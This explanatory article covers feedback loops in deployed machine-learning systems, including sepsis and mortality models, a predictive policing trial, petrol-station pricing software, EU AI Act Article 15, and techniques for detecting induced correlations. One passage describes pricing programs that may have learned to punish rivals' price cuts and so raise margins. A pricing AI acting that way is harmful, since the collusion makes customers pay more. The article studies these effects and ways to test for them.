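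Retraining can also damage a model that works. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors prevent it with fluids and a steroid. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the records. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians act on the warnings, because a model that loses accuracy while doctors follow it closely may be working.

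All of these examples are hypothetical. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of how predictions change what they predict, also uses an imagined mortality model to illustrate self-fulfilling predictions. Neither van Amsterdam's proof nor Balcarcel's article contains patient data showing that a model in use has done this, and such data would be hard to obtain. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient never to regain consciousness, nobody learns whether the patient would have. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is a neurology case study of this problem in which experts judge what would have happened to a patient under different treatment. Their judgements may share the original doctors' pessimism.

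### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Police forces have tested prediction programs by assigning their use at random, which hospitals have rarely done. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) then used arrest records from the Los Angeles trial to test whether the program had changed who was arrested.

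The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and spent their spare patrol time in those boxes. On randomly chosen days, the boxes came from a program that forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars. On the other days, a crime analyst drew them. The officers didn't know whether their map came from the program or the analyst.

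The table lists the result for analyst days first and program days second. Brantingham and colleagues adjusted the arrests on program days in North Hollywood to account for a smaller number of days.

| | Foothill | North Hollywood | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole division | 1,016 / 1,092 | 1,614 / 1,531 | 2,840 / 2,702 |
| Share of these who were Black or Latino | 80.4% / 80.0% | 72.4% / 72.4% | 96.1% / 97.3% |
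| Arrests inside the boxes | 33 / 61 | 34 / 57 | 102 / 208 |
| Reported crimes inside the boxes | 221 / 714 | 485 / 1,021 | 993 / 1,937 |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the boxes | 14.9 / 8.5 | 7.0 / 5.6 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

Across the three divisions combined, the mix of Black, Latino and white people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. In Southwest, arrests of white people fell from 110 to 73, a larger drop than chance would usually produce in a single comparison. But with three groups in three divisions, one such result isn't very surprising.

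Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled on program days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, since the program's boxes also contained roughly two to three times as many reported crimes. Arrests per reported crime fell in Foothill and did not change significantly elsewhere.

This is good evidence that switching from an analyst's map to the program's map did not make arrests more racially unequal in these divisions. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the arrests were fair under either map. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in an arrest.

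The trial provides much less evidence about the loop that Ensign and colleagues modelled, in which patrols create records that lead to more patrols. Its program used the same algorithm as Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation, but with data on burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report, instead of drug crimes. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for a program trained on arrests or on crimes that depend on officers' discretion.

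Even for burglary, the design could easily miss a feedback loop. The program and the analysts took turns forecasting crime in the same neighbourhoods, and crimes recorded on days when one was used could influence the forecasts for days when the other was. A distortion that built up over months would therefore affect both sets of days, and comparing them would cancel out much of it. The analysts also relied on police data, so their maps may have contained their own loop.

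Dividing arrests by reported crimes assumes patrols don't affect the number of reports. If officers in a box discover crimes that nobody would otherwise have reported, those crimes enter the denominator and make the arrest rate look lower. Brantingham and colleagues didn't separate residents' reports from officers' discoveries. To measure the loop, researchers would need to keep whole neighbourhoods on one method for a long time and compare the police records with an outside source, such as a victim survey.

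The trial's effect on crime is also uncertain. At the average amount of patrol time, reported crime fell by 7.4% with the program's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps. CrimeSolutions, a website of the US Department of Justice, describes the program's advantage as statistically significant. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original trial, write that the estimates are too imprecise for that conclusion. In the journal version of their paper, they disclose that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded and are directors of PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing. These ties make their caution about the drop in crime more persuasive, but they are also a reason for independent researchers to check the reassuring result on arrests.

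### Proxies that nobody chose

The Los Angeles program used only the place and time of past crimes, but place can stand in for race. On analyst days, 15% of the people arrested in North Hollywood were Black, compared with 66% in Southwest. If a program moved patrols that make 100 arrests from North Hollywood to Southwest, and the racial mix of arrests in Southwest stayed the same, about 51 more of those arrested would be Black. The trial could not show such an effect because it changed where officers went within a division and never moved them between divisions.

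People can argue about whether the result is fair when patrols move because of a real difference in burglary. But if the difference in the data comes from earlier patrols, as in the urn model, the program treats residents of one area as a greater risk because the police used to look for crime there. This can happen without anyone intending it or giving the program a list of neighbourhoods by race.

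Caruana and colleagues warn that because pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive unusually intensive treatment, a neural network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk of death and recommend sending them home. The researchers did not report finding this in their networks. Deleting pregnancy from the data might not prevent it, because a network might infer pregnancy from a combination of age, sex and blood tests.

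To find such a proxy, an engineer has to compare the system's decisions across groups, which requires data on the protected trait. European privacy law restricts the use of that data. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a 2026 law, widened an exception that lets companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The exception used to cover providers of high-risk AI systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. One example in the law of why this is needed is risk-scoring tools for permits and licences, which can shut some groups out of public services.

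### Margins at German petrol stations

In pricing, the harm is to customers, who pay more. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. There was no public list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals.

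Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. For example, a manager might buy it because a new housing estate has brought more customers. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it, because a brand's decision to introduce the software across the country is unlikely to depend on one housing estate.

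In a 2020 version of the study, adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted and did not change if only one had. In the 2024 version, margins in markets with three stations likewise rose only if all three had adopted.

The increase seems to depend on how several programs affect one another. If it came only from better predictions of customer behavior, a station without competitors should have gained too. At least three mechanisms would fit this pattern.

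- The programs may have learned to punish a rival's price cut, as in the simulation by Calvano and colleagues.
- They may have reacted so quickly that a price cut no longer won customers, even without learning to punish anyone.
- Their prices may have drifted together and made customers look less sensitive to price, as in Baek and colleagues' proof.

Only the third mechanism involves an induced correlation. It is plausible if the programs left out rivals' prices, but they could easily have included them, because German stations must report every price change to a public database almost at once. Light and Wang's results suggest that complete data on rivals would remove the bias. Assad and colleagues could see the prices but not the programs' calculations, so their study can't establish which mechanism operated.

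The timing doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. In the 2020 version, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. The researchers took this as a sign that the programs had needed time to learn to avoid competition. But prices that slowly drift together would also take time to rise, and the delay would depend on how often the software updates its estimates.

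The mechanism matters because the remedies differ. More independent price experiments would help against a biased estimate of demand, but might do little about programs that punish price cuts. A station owner has little reason to investigate. When the program raises the price, few customers leave and profits go up, its estimate of demand seems correct, even though customers may have stayed only because the station across the road raised its price too.

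### A European duty that does not apply yet

The EU AI Act regulates feedback loops in *Article 15*, which sets accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk AI systems. The article's fourth paragraph covers such systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loop.

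This duty was due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and emergency triage. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed it in July 2026. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which concerns regulated products such as medical devices. The EU attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

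*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems with Article 15 more generally. For feedback loops, the main difficulty is the phrase "continue to learn". It clearly covers a program that updates itself every night. It is less clear whether it covers a model that stays fixed for a year until its developer replaces it with a retrained version, although the loop is the same. The duty probably would not apply to the radiotherapy model, which does its damage without learning after its release. Petrol pricing and shop recommendations are not on the Annex III list.

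Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life, including in accuracy. A simple reading of this could count against a sepsis warning that becomes less accurate because doctors prevent the emergencies it predicts, while the radiotherapy model would pass if judged by its AUC. In the preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly criticized American and European medical regulators, whose plans for monitoring models after release focused on predictive performance. The researchers also want hospitals to track patients' treatments and outcomes.

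## Tests of ways to detect and remove induced correlations

An induced correlation can pass an ordinary test because the system has shaped the test data as well as the training data. To find one, engineers need something the loop has not influenced, such as an old copy of the model, a separate group of customers or a decision made by coin toss. Some of these take almost no effort, while others require a company to treat people differently at random.

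### Accuracy that rises by itself

Khritankov's simulation of a house-price system shows why accuracy on logged data can't reveal the problem. Each round trained a model on three quarters of the latest sales and tested it on the rest. Some buyers then paid a price close to the model's estimate, and their purchases replaced the oldest sales in the data. Over successive rounds, R² (the share of price variation in the test sales that the model explained) rose towards 1, a perfect score. It rose faster when more buyers followed the estimates, and sometimes fell when fewer than half did.

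Suppose the model initially explains 70% of the variation in house prices. Every buyer then follows its estimate, but not exactly, and the variance of prices around the estimates is 30% of the variance of the model's earlier errors. Once these sales have replaced all the old ones, the unexplained variance falls from 0.30 to 0.09, so R² rises to 0.70/0.79, or 0.89. After another complete replacement, R² is 0.96, although the model has learned nothing more about houses. R² rises even when the test sales are new to the model, because the buyers saw its estimates before they paid.

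A mathematical analysis, *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023), also finds that such a loop makes models underestimate their error, which leads sellers to rely too much on the price estimates.

Khritankov proposes four checks for a hidden feedback loop:

1. Trace the data. A loop is possible if the people who rely on the predictions also supply the data, or if they affect the environment that does.
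2. Estimate how people use the predictions. The warning signs are that more than half of them follow the predictions, and that their decisions scatter less than the model's errors do.
3. Before release, simulate a round on pairs of different data sets. If the model scores 0.60 and 0.80 on a pair before the round, and 0.75 and 0.85 after it, the gap has halved. A gap that always shrinks by at least some fixed factor suggests a loop.
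4. After release, keep testing a simple, stable model. Its score should not improve over time.

These checks take little effort, but none is conclusive. The gap in the third check would also shrink if fresh sales from the same market refilled both data sets, so engineers should repeat the simulation with buyers who ignore the estimates. In the fourth check, the simple model could improve because the market has become calmer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, states more generally that detecting a change in the data does not establish its cause.

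Veprikov and colleagues measure the same tendency by counting how many prediction errors fall in a narrow band around zero. If house-price errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of €10,000, about 8% of them fall within €1,000 of zero. If a loop halves the standard deviation, the share doubles to about 16%. Both approaches detect shrinking errors, so they could easily miss the false link between lanterns and grinders, which can arise without any change in accuracy.

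### An untrained copy as a control

Language-model developers can run the same tests on a self-trained model and on a frozen copy that gets no self-training. Any change in the copy's results must be noise. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, call this a measured null, the value a statistic takes when the model has learned nothing. They put the language model Qwen3-8B through three rounds of self-training on mathematics problems and compared it with its frozen copy.

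When the frozen copy answered each of 200 problems once in two runs, it appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9. Most of these changes came from the way the server processed many requests together. With 128 answers to each problem instead of one, the copy appeared to forget one problem and learn none.

A common measure of new ability also failed. It counts a problem as newly solved if the original model got it wrong in all 128 attempts and the trained model solved it at least once. The table shows the result on 60 competition problems.

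| What the model trained on | Share of unsolved problems that became "newly solved" |
|---|---|
| Nothing (110 comparisons of the frozen copy) | 0–36%, average 18% |
| Its own answers, chosen by majority vote (3 runs) | 17–36% |
| Its own answers, kept if correct (1 run) | 32% |
| Answers from a stronger model (3 runs) | 55–67% |

Without the first row, the self-trained models would seem to have gained new abilities. Xu and colleagues then pooled 11 tests of the untrained model, or 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked each problem for a statistically significant improvement. Of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times, training on the stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11 per run, and self-training improved zero to two. The frozen copy showed no significant improvements.

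The control also revealed losses in the model that kept its own correct answers. Its average accuracy on 1,163 problems rose by 5.6 percentage points, but it could no longer reliably solve 106 of them, while a frozen copy appeared to lose about 8. In another run, the model's answers increasingly agreed with one another just before it collapsed into endless repetition, so agreement was again a poor sign that the model was working well.

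This kind of control is cheap. The extra tests for the single-answer problem cost $27, and the results for "newly solved" problems cost nothing more because every experiment had started by testing the untrained model. However, the null has to be estimated from repeated tests of the untrained model. Estimates from four tests still varied too much, and a stable value required nine.

Unlike the parallel model that Gupte and colleagues trained on fresh human text, a frozen copy doesn't control for the effects of further training in general. Xu and colleagues also tested only one family of models and three rounds of training.

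Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, compared a self-trained model with the original to see what self-training had added. The models wrote short programs that transform text, which a computer can check exactly. The self-trained model solved more tasks than the original when each had eight attempts per task, but fewer when each had 64. This reversal occurred in all four training runs, which suggests that self-training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce but did not enable it to produce new ones. Strozzi regards four runs as only indicative.

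Companies can measure the differences that arise by chance in a live service by splitting its users into two groups and treating both identically, which is called an A/A test. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), a standard test that treated every exchange with an AI agent as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of such splits. Exchanges with the same user resemble one another, and a few heavy users can shift an average. The remedy was to group exchanges by user and set the alarm thresholds from the observed noise.

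### People whom the system leaves alone

To learn how the recommender has affected customers, the shop needs a comparison group whose displays don't depend on it, because a frozen model can't show this. The shop could choose customers at random, use separate coin tosses to decide whether to show each of them the lantern and the grinder, and then check whether grinder buyers still buy more lanterns.

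The group has to be large. If one viewer in ten buys each product, 1,000 such customers include about 50 grinder buyers. On average, 2.5 of those 50 will also buy a lantern if the two purchases are unrelated, and 5 will if the link from the log is real. Chance can easily hide that difference. With 10,000 customers, the expected numbers rise to 25 and 50, which are far enough apart to distinguish.

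The shop can also train a parallel model on this group alone. If the main model gives a lot of weight to grinder purchases when it predicts lantern sales and the parallel model gives them none, the link probably comes from the display. But the parallel model will be less precise. If its group supplies 2% of the data, the usual margin of error on each estimate is about seven times as large.

Customers in the comparison group must also stay there for several learning rounds, since a loop may take time to have an effect. The Los Angeles police trial did not allow that time because it switched maps from day to day. Contact between groups can also hide the effect. For example, customers who never see the recommender may still see a bestseller list that reflects purchases it led others to make.

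### Predictions assigned by coin toss

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes testing whether predictions influence outcomes by assigning the predictions at random during data collection, before training a model. A lender, for example, could label borrowers "high risk" or "low risk" at random and compare how often each group defaults. Because the two groups are alike on average, a clear difference shows that the labels affect whether borrowers default. Comparing past borrowers by predicted risk would not show this, because a useful model puts different kinds of people in the two groups.

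They give a formula for the number of cases needed in each group. If a share a of one group and a share b of the other default, then

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

This gives 98 borrowers per group for default rates of 10% and 20%, and about 7,200 for rates of 10% and 11%. These figures are too low for planning. With groups of that size, the expected result lies exactly on the usual threshold for significance, so the lender would miss the effect about half of the time. The lender would need roughly twice as many borrowers to detect it 80% of the time.

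Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page at random. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position seemed to affect clicks on the men's pages, where chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1.4% of the time, but not on the women's pages. The effect was so small that the method found it in 52% of random samples of 100,000 records from the men's pages, and in only 9% of samples of 10,000. There is no independent evidence of whether the effect is real, so the test illustrates the sample sizes the method needs better than it illustrates the method's accuracy.

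The method can also miss effects that cancel out. If a "high risk" label makes half of borrowers more careful and pushes the other half into default, the average may not change.

Predictions can influence who arrives next as well as what happens to the people already there. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for the first effect. The test labels some cases by an arbitrary pattern instead of using the model, such as calling payments in one size range fraudulent and those in the next range honest. After a fixed number of cases, the labels swap. If one kind of case becomes more common whenever it receives a particular label, the labels are influencing which cases arrive.

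In simulations, this test raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although the researchers had set the significance threshold at 1%. It also worked less well once the ordinary model had brought the loop to a stable state, because the stream of cases had stopped changing. A company should therefore run the test before the loop stabilizes.

A model that passes one test for feedback may still develop a problem later. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) describes a pilot test on a model that engineers were about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. The method accurately recovered feedback simulated in a data set of about 100,000 records. But the paper warns that a harmless-looking change could later strengthen the feedback in a large system.

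### Counting rare records more often

Exploration can correct a loop as well as detect it. If a system makes some choices at random and records the probability of each choice, analysts can weight each case by one divided by its probability of entering the data, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A case recorded with probability 0.1 counts ten times, because it represents itself and about nine similar cases that the system did not record. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction for police patrols that uses the same principle.

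In the bank's fraud example, this weighting removes the false correlation of −0.5 if the bank records exactly 10 of the 100 small domestic payments. But the number recorded varies by chance, and the weight magnifies that variation.

| Chance of recording each payment | Weight | Average number recorded | Typical error in the estimated total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50 | ±10 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | ±30 |
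| 1% | 100 | 1 | ±100 |
| 0% | Undefined | 0 | No estimate possible |

At 10%, the bank will usually record between 7 and 13 of these payments, which puts the corrected correlation between about −0.09 and +0.07, much better than −0.5. Rare events are harder to estimate. Suppose 2 of the 100 payments are fraudulent. The bank has an 81% chance of recording neither and estimating no fraud, an 18% chance of recording one and estimating 10 cases, and a 1% chance of recording both and estimating 20. These estimates average 2, the correct number, but none of them is close to it.

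Analysts can limit the variation by capping the weights, but this brings back some of the bias. If each payment can count at most five times, the 10 recorded payments stand for only 50, and a correlation of about −0.17 remains. Weighting cannot correct for cases that have zero probability of being recorded, because there are no records to weight. A program that always chooses its top-ranked option gives every other option a probability of zero, however much data it collects.

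The bank must record the probabilities when it makes each choice, because estimating them afterwards is less reliable. Jadidinejad and colleagues estimated them afterwards in their recommender tests, using the number of ratings as a proxy for exposure. Weighting also can't recover an outcome that the system has changed. If investigators stop a fraudulent payment before it causes a loss, a weight of ten makes it count as ten payments without a loss.

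Exploration costs money. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visitors, and one in ten buys the product it recommends. If it shows 2% of visitors a random product instead, and only 2% of those buy, it loses about 160 of 10,000 sales. A lender pays far more. If it approves 1,000 applicants it would normally reject, and 30% default at a loss of €5,000 each, the data cost €1.5 million, minus the interest from those who repay. Some exploration can recover its cost. In Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, users accepted more items when the system made some random recommendations. In pricing, firms that keep varying their prices independently can keep them near the competitive level, which benefits customers more than the firms that bear the cost.

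### Changing the starting conditions

Random exploration varies the system's choices. Engineers can instead vary the inputs to find out which one an expert actually responds to. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) do this for imitation learners in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*.

In the brake-light example, the engineers could start many short drives in a simulator, choosing at random whether the pedestrian is present and whether the light is on. If the driver's braking depends on the pedestrian but not on the light, the engineers should leave the light out of the learning program's inputs.

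A program usually receives a camera image, so Pfrommer and colleagues' method first breaks the image down into separate features. For each feature, it looks for a starting condition, such as an object's position, that is statistically related both to the feature and to what the expert does shortly afterwards. If it finds none, it hides the feature from the program. They prove that, under their assumptions, the method never hides a feature that influences the expert. It may keep some that don't, but randomising the starting conditions reduces their number.

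The method needs new demonstrations, but unlike DAgger, it doesn't require asking the expert further questions. It also assumes that the expert reacts the same way throughout a task and that engineers can set the starting conditions. Setting them is realistic for a robot or a simulator but much less so on a busy road.

### Fresh data in each round

Adding real data weakens a self-training loop, but there is no agreed minimum amount. Taori and Hashimoto's limit depends on the share of labels that people supply. Studies of image and motion generators reach different conclusions depending on how the model is trained in each round. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (Gillman, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Alemohammad and co-authors retrained models from scratch each time and found that only fresh real data in every round prevented decline. It also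 reports that Bertrand and co-authors continued training the existing model and found that the original real data could be enough if the proportion of synthetic data was low.

Gillman and colleagues added a step that corrects synthetic data before training. Their proof guarantees stability only if the amount of synthetic data stays below a limit. In the most favourable case, the limit without correction is half the amount of real data. It rises to two thirds if the correction moves the model's output halfway towards the best that this type of model can achieve, and approaches the full amount of real data as the correction becomes perfect.

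They tested the idea on a program that generates human movement from written descriptions. After 50 rounds without correction, the movements did not match the descriptions and violated the laws of physics. With a physics simulator correcting the movements, the program still worked, even with as much synthetic data as real data. The proof does not guarantee this result. The approach requires a reliable outside standard, and no simulator can determine what a shop's customers would have bought under a different display.

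Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models*, studied what data is needed to control errors as the number of training rounds grows. Models trained only on synthetic data can keep errors under control if the number of training examples grows with the fourth power of the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds requires 16 times as many examples. Alternatively, the last round can include real data, in a share proportional to (i − 1)/i after i rounds. That expression is 0.5 for two rounds and 0.9 for ten, but the result leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give the exact share needed. They also prove that when the amount of real data is fixed, adding synthetic data first raises their upper limit on the error and then, past a certain point, lowers it. The proofs cover simplified models with a single hidden layer.

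A dataset can contain a false link even when its overall error is small. Fu and colleagues measure error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the shop's original log, grinder buyers seemed twice as likely as others to buy a lantern. The distance between that log and a log with the same sales of each product but no link is only 0.005, because few customers buy either product. Developers concerned about a particular correlation therefore have to measure it directly.

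### Paired answers and filtered training data

Developers of language models can test whether a reward favors a feature by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in that feature, such as a goblin in one and a different metaphor in the other. If the reward favored neither version, the one with the goblin would score higher in about 200 of 400 pairs, with a standard error of 10. A count of 240 would be four standard errors higher, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

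The rewriting can introduce bias, for instance by making the sentence clumsier. Developers can check for this with a second set of pairs in which they replace one ordinary metaphor with another, which gives a baseline for the effect of rewriting alone. The test takes few resources, but it finds only preferences that someone has thought to look for, and it does not show how far a preference will spread during training.

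Once developers have identified an unwanted feature, they can filter it out of the training data, as OpenAI did with creature words. Suppose 2,000 of a million examples contain the feature, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly removes 1% of the rest. It leaves 100 bad examples and removes 9,980 good ones, so about five in six of the removed examples are harmless. Filtering can also miss traits that leave no visible trace, as the experiments with owls and lists of numbers showed.

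A careless filter can induce a new correlation in the same way as selective recording, by determining which cases stay in the data. Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are playful, and the two traits are independent. If developers remove every answer that is both long and playful, none of the remaining long answers is playful, and the next model may learn that long answers should be serious.

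### Patients and other firms' systems

Some feedback loops can't be tested experimentally because the experiment would harm people. Researchers could not ethically assign predictions of death to patients at random to test whether those predictions influence treatment. Even withholding a prediction can be unethical. If a sepsis warning saves one patient in 100, about ten more patients will die if 1,000 go without it. A trial is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the warning helps, but at that stage the hospital also has the least experience of how doctors respond to it.

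A hospital that can't introduce a model everywhere at once could randomly choose which wards receive it first. The wards still waiting would serve as a comparison group, and the hospital wouldn't be withholding warnings it could already provide. The comparison ends when the last ward receives the model, so it will miss effects that take years to develop. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that using a model may be wrong if its influence is too subtle for an acceptable experiment or any other method to detect.

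Experiments are harder to interpret when the feedback loop runs through another company's system. A petrol station can vary its own prices at random, but if a rival's software reacts within minutes, the experiment measures the customers' response and the rival's response together. The station would need frequent data on the rival's prices to separate them, and it can't experiment on the rival's program. A comparison group doesn't help, since all of the station's customers can see the rival's prices.
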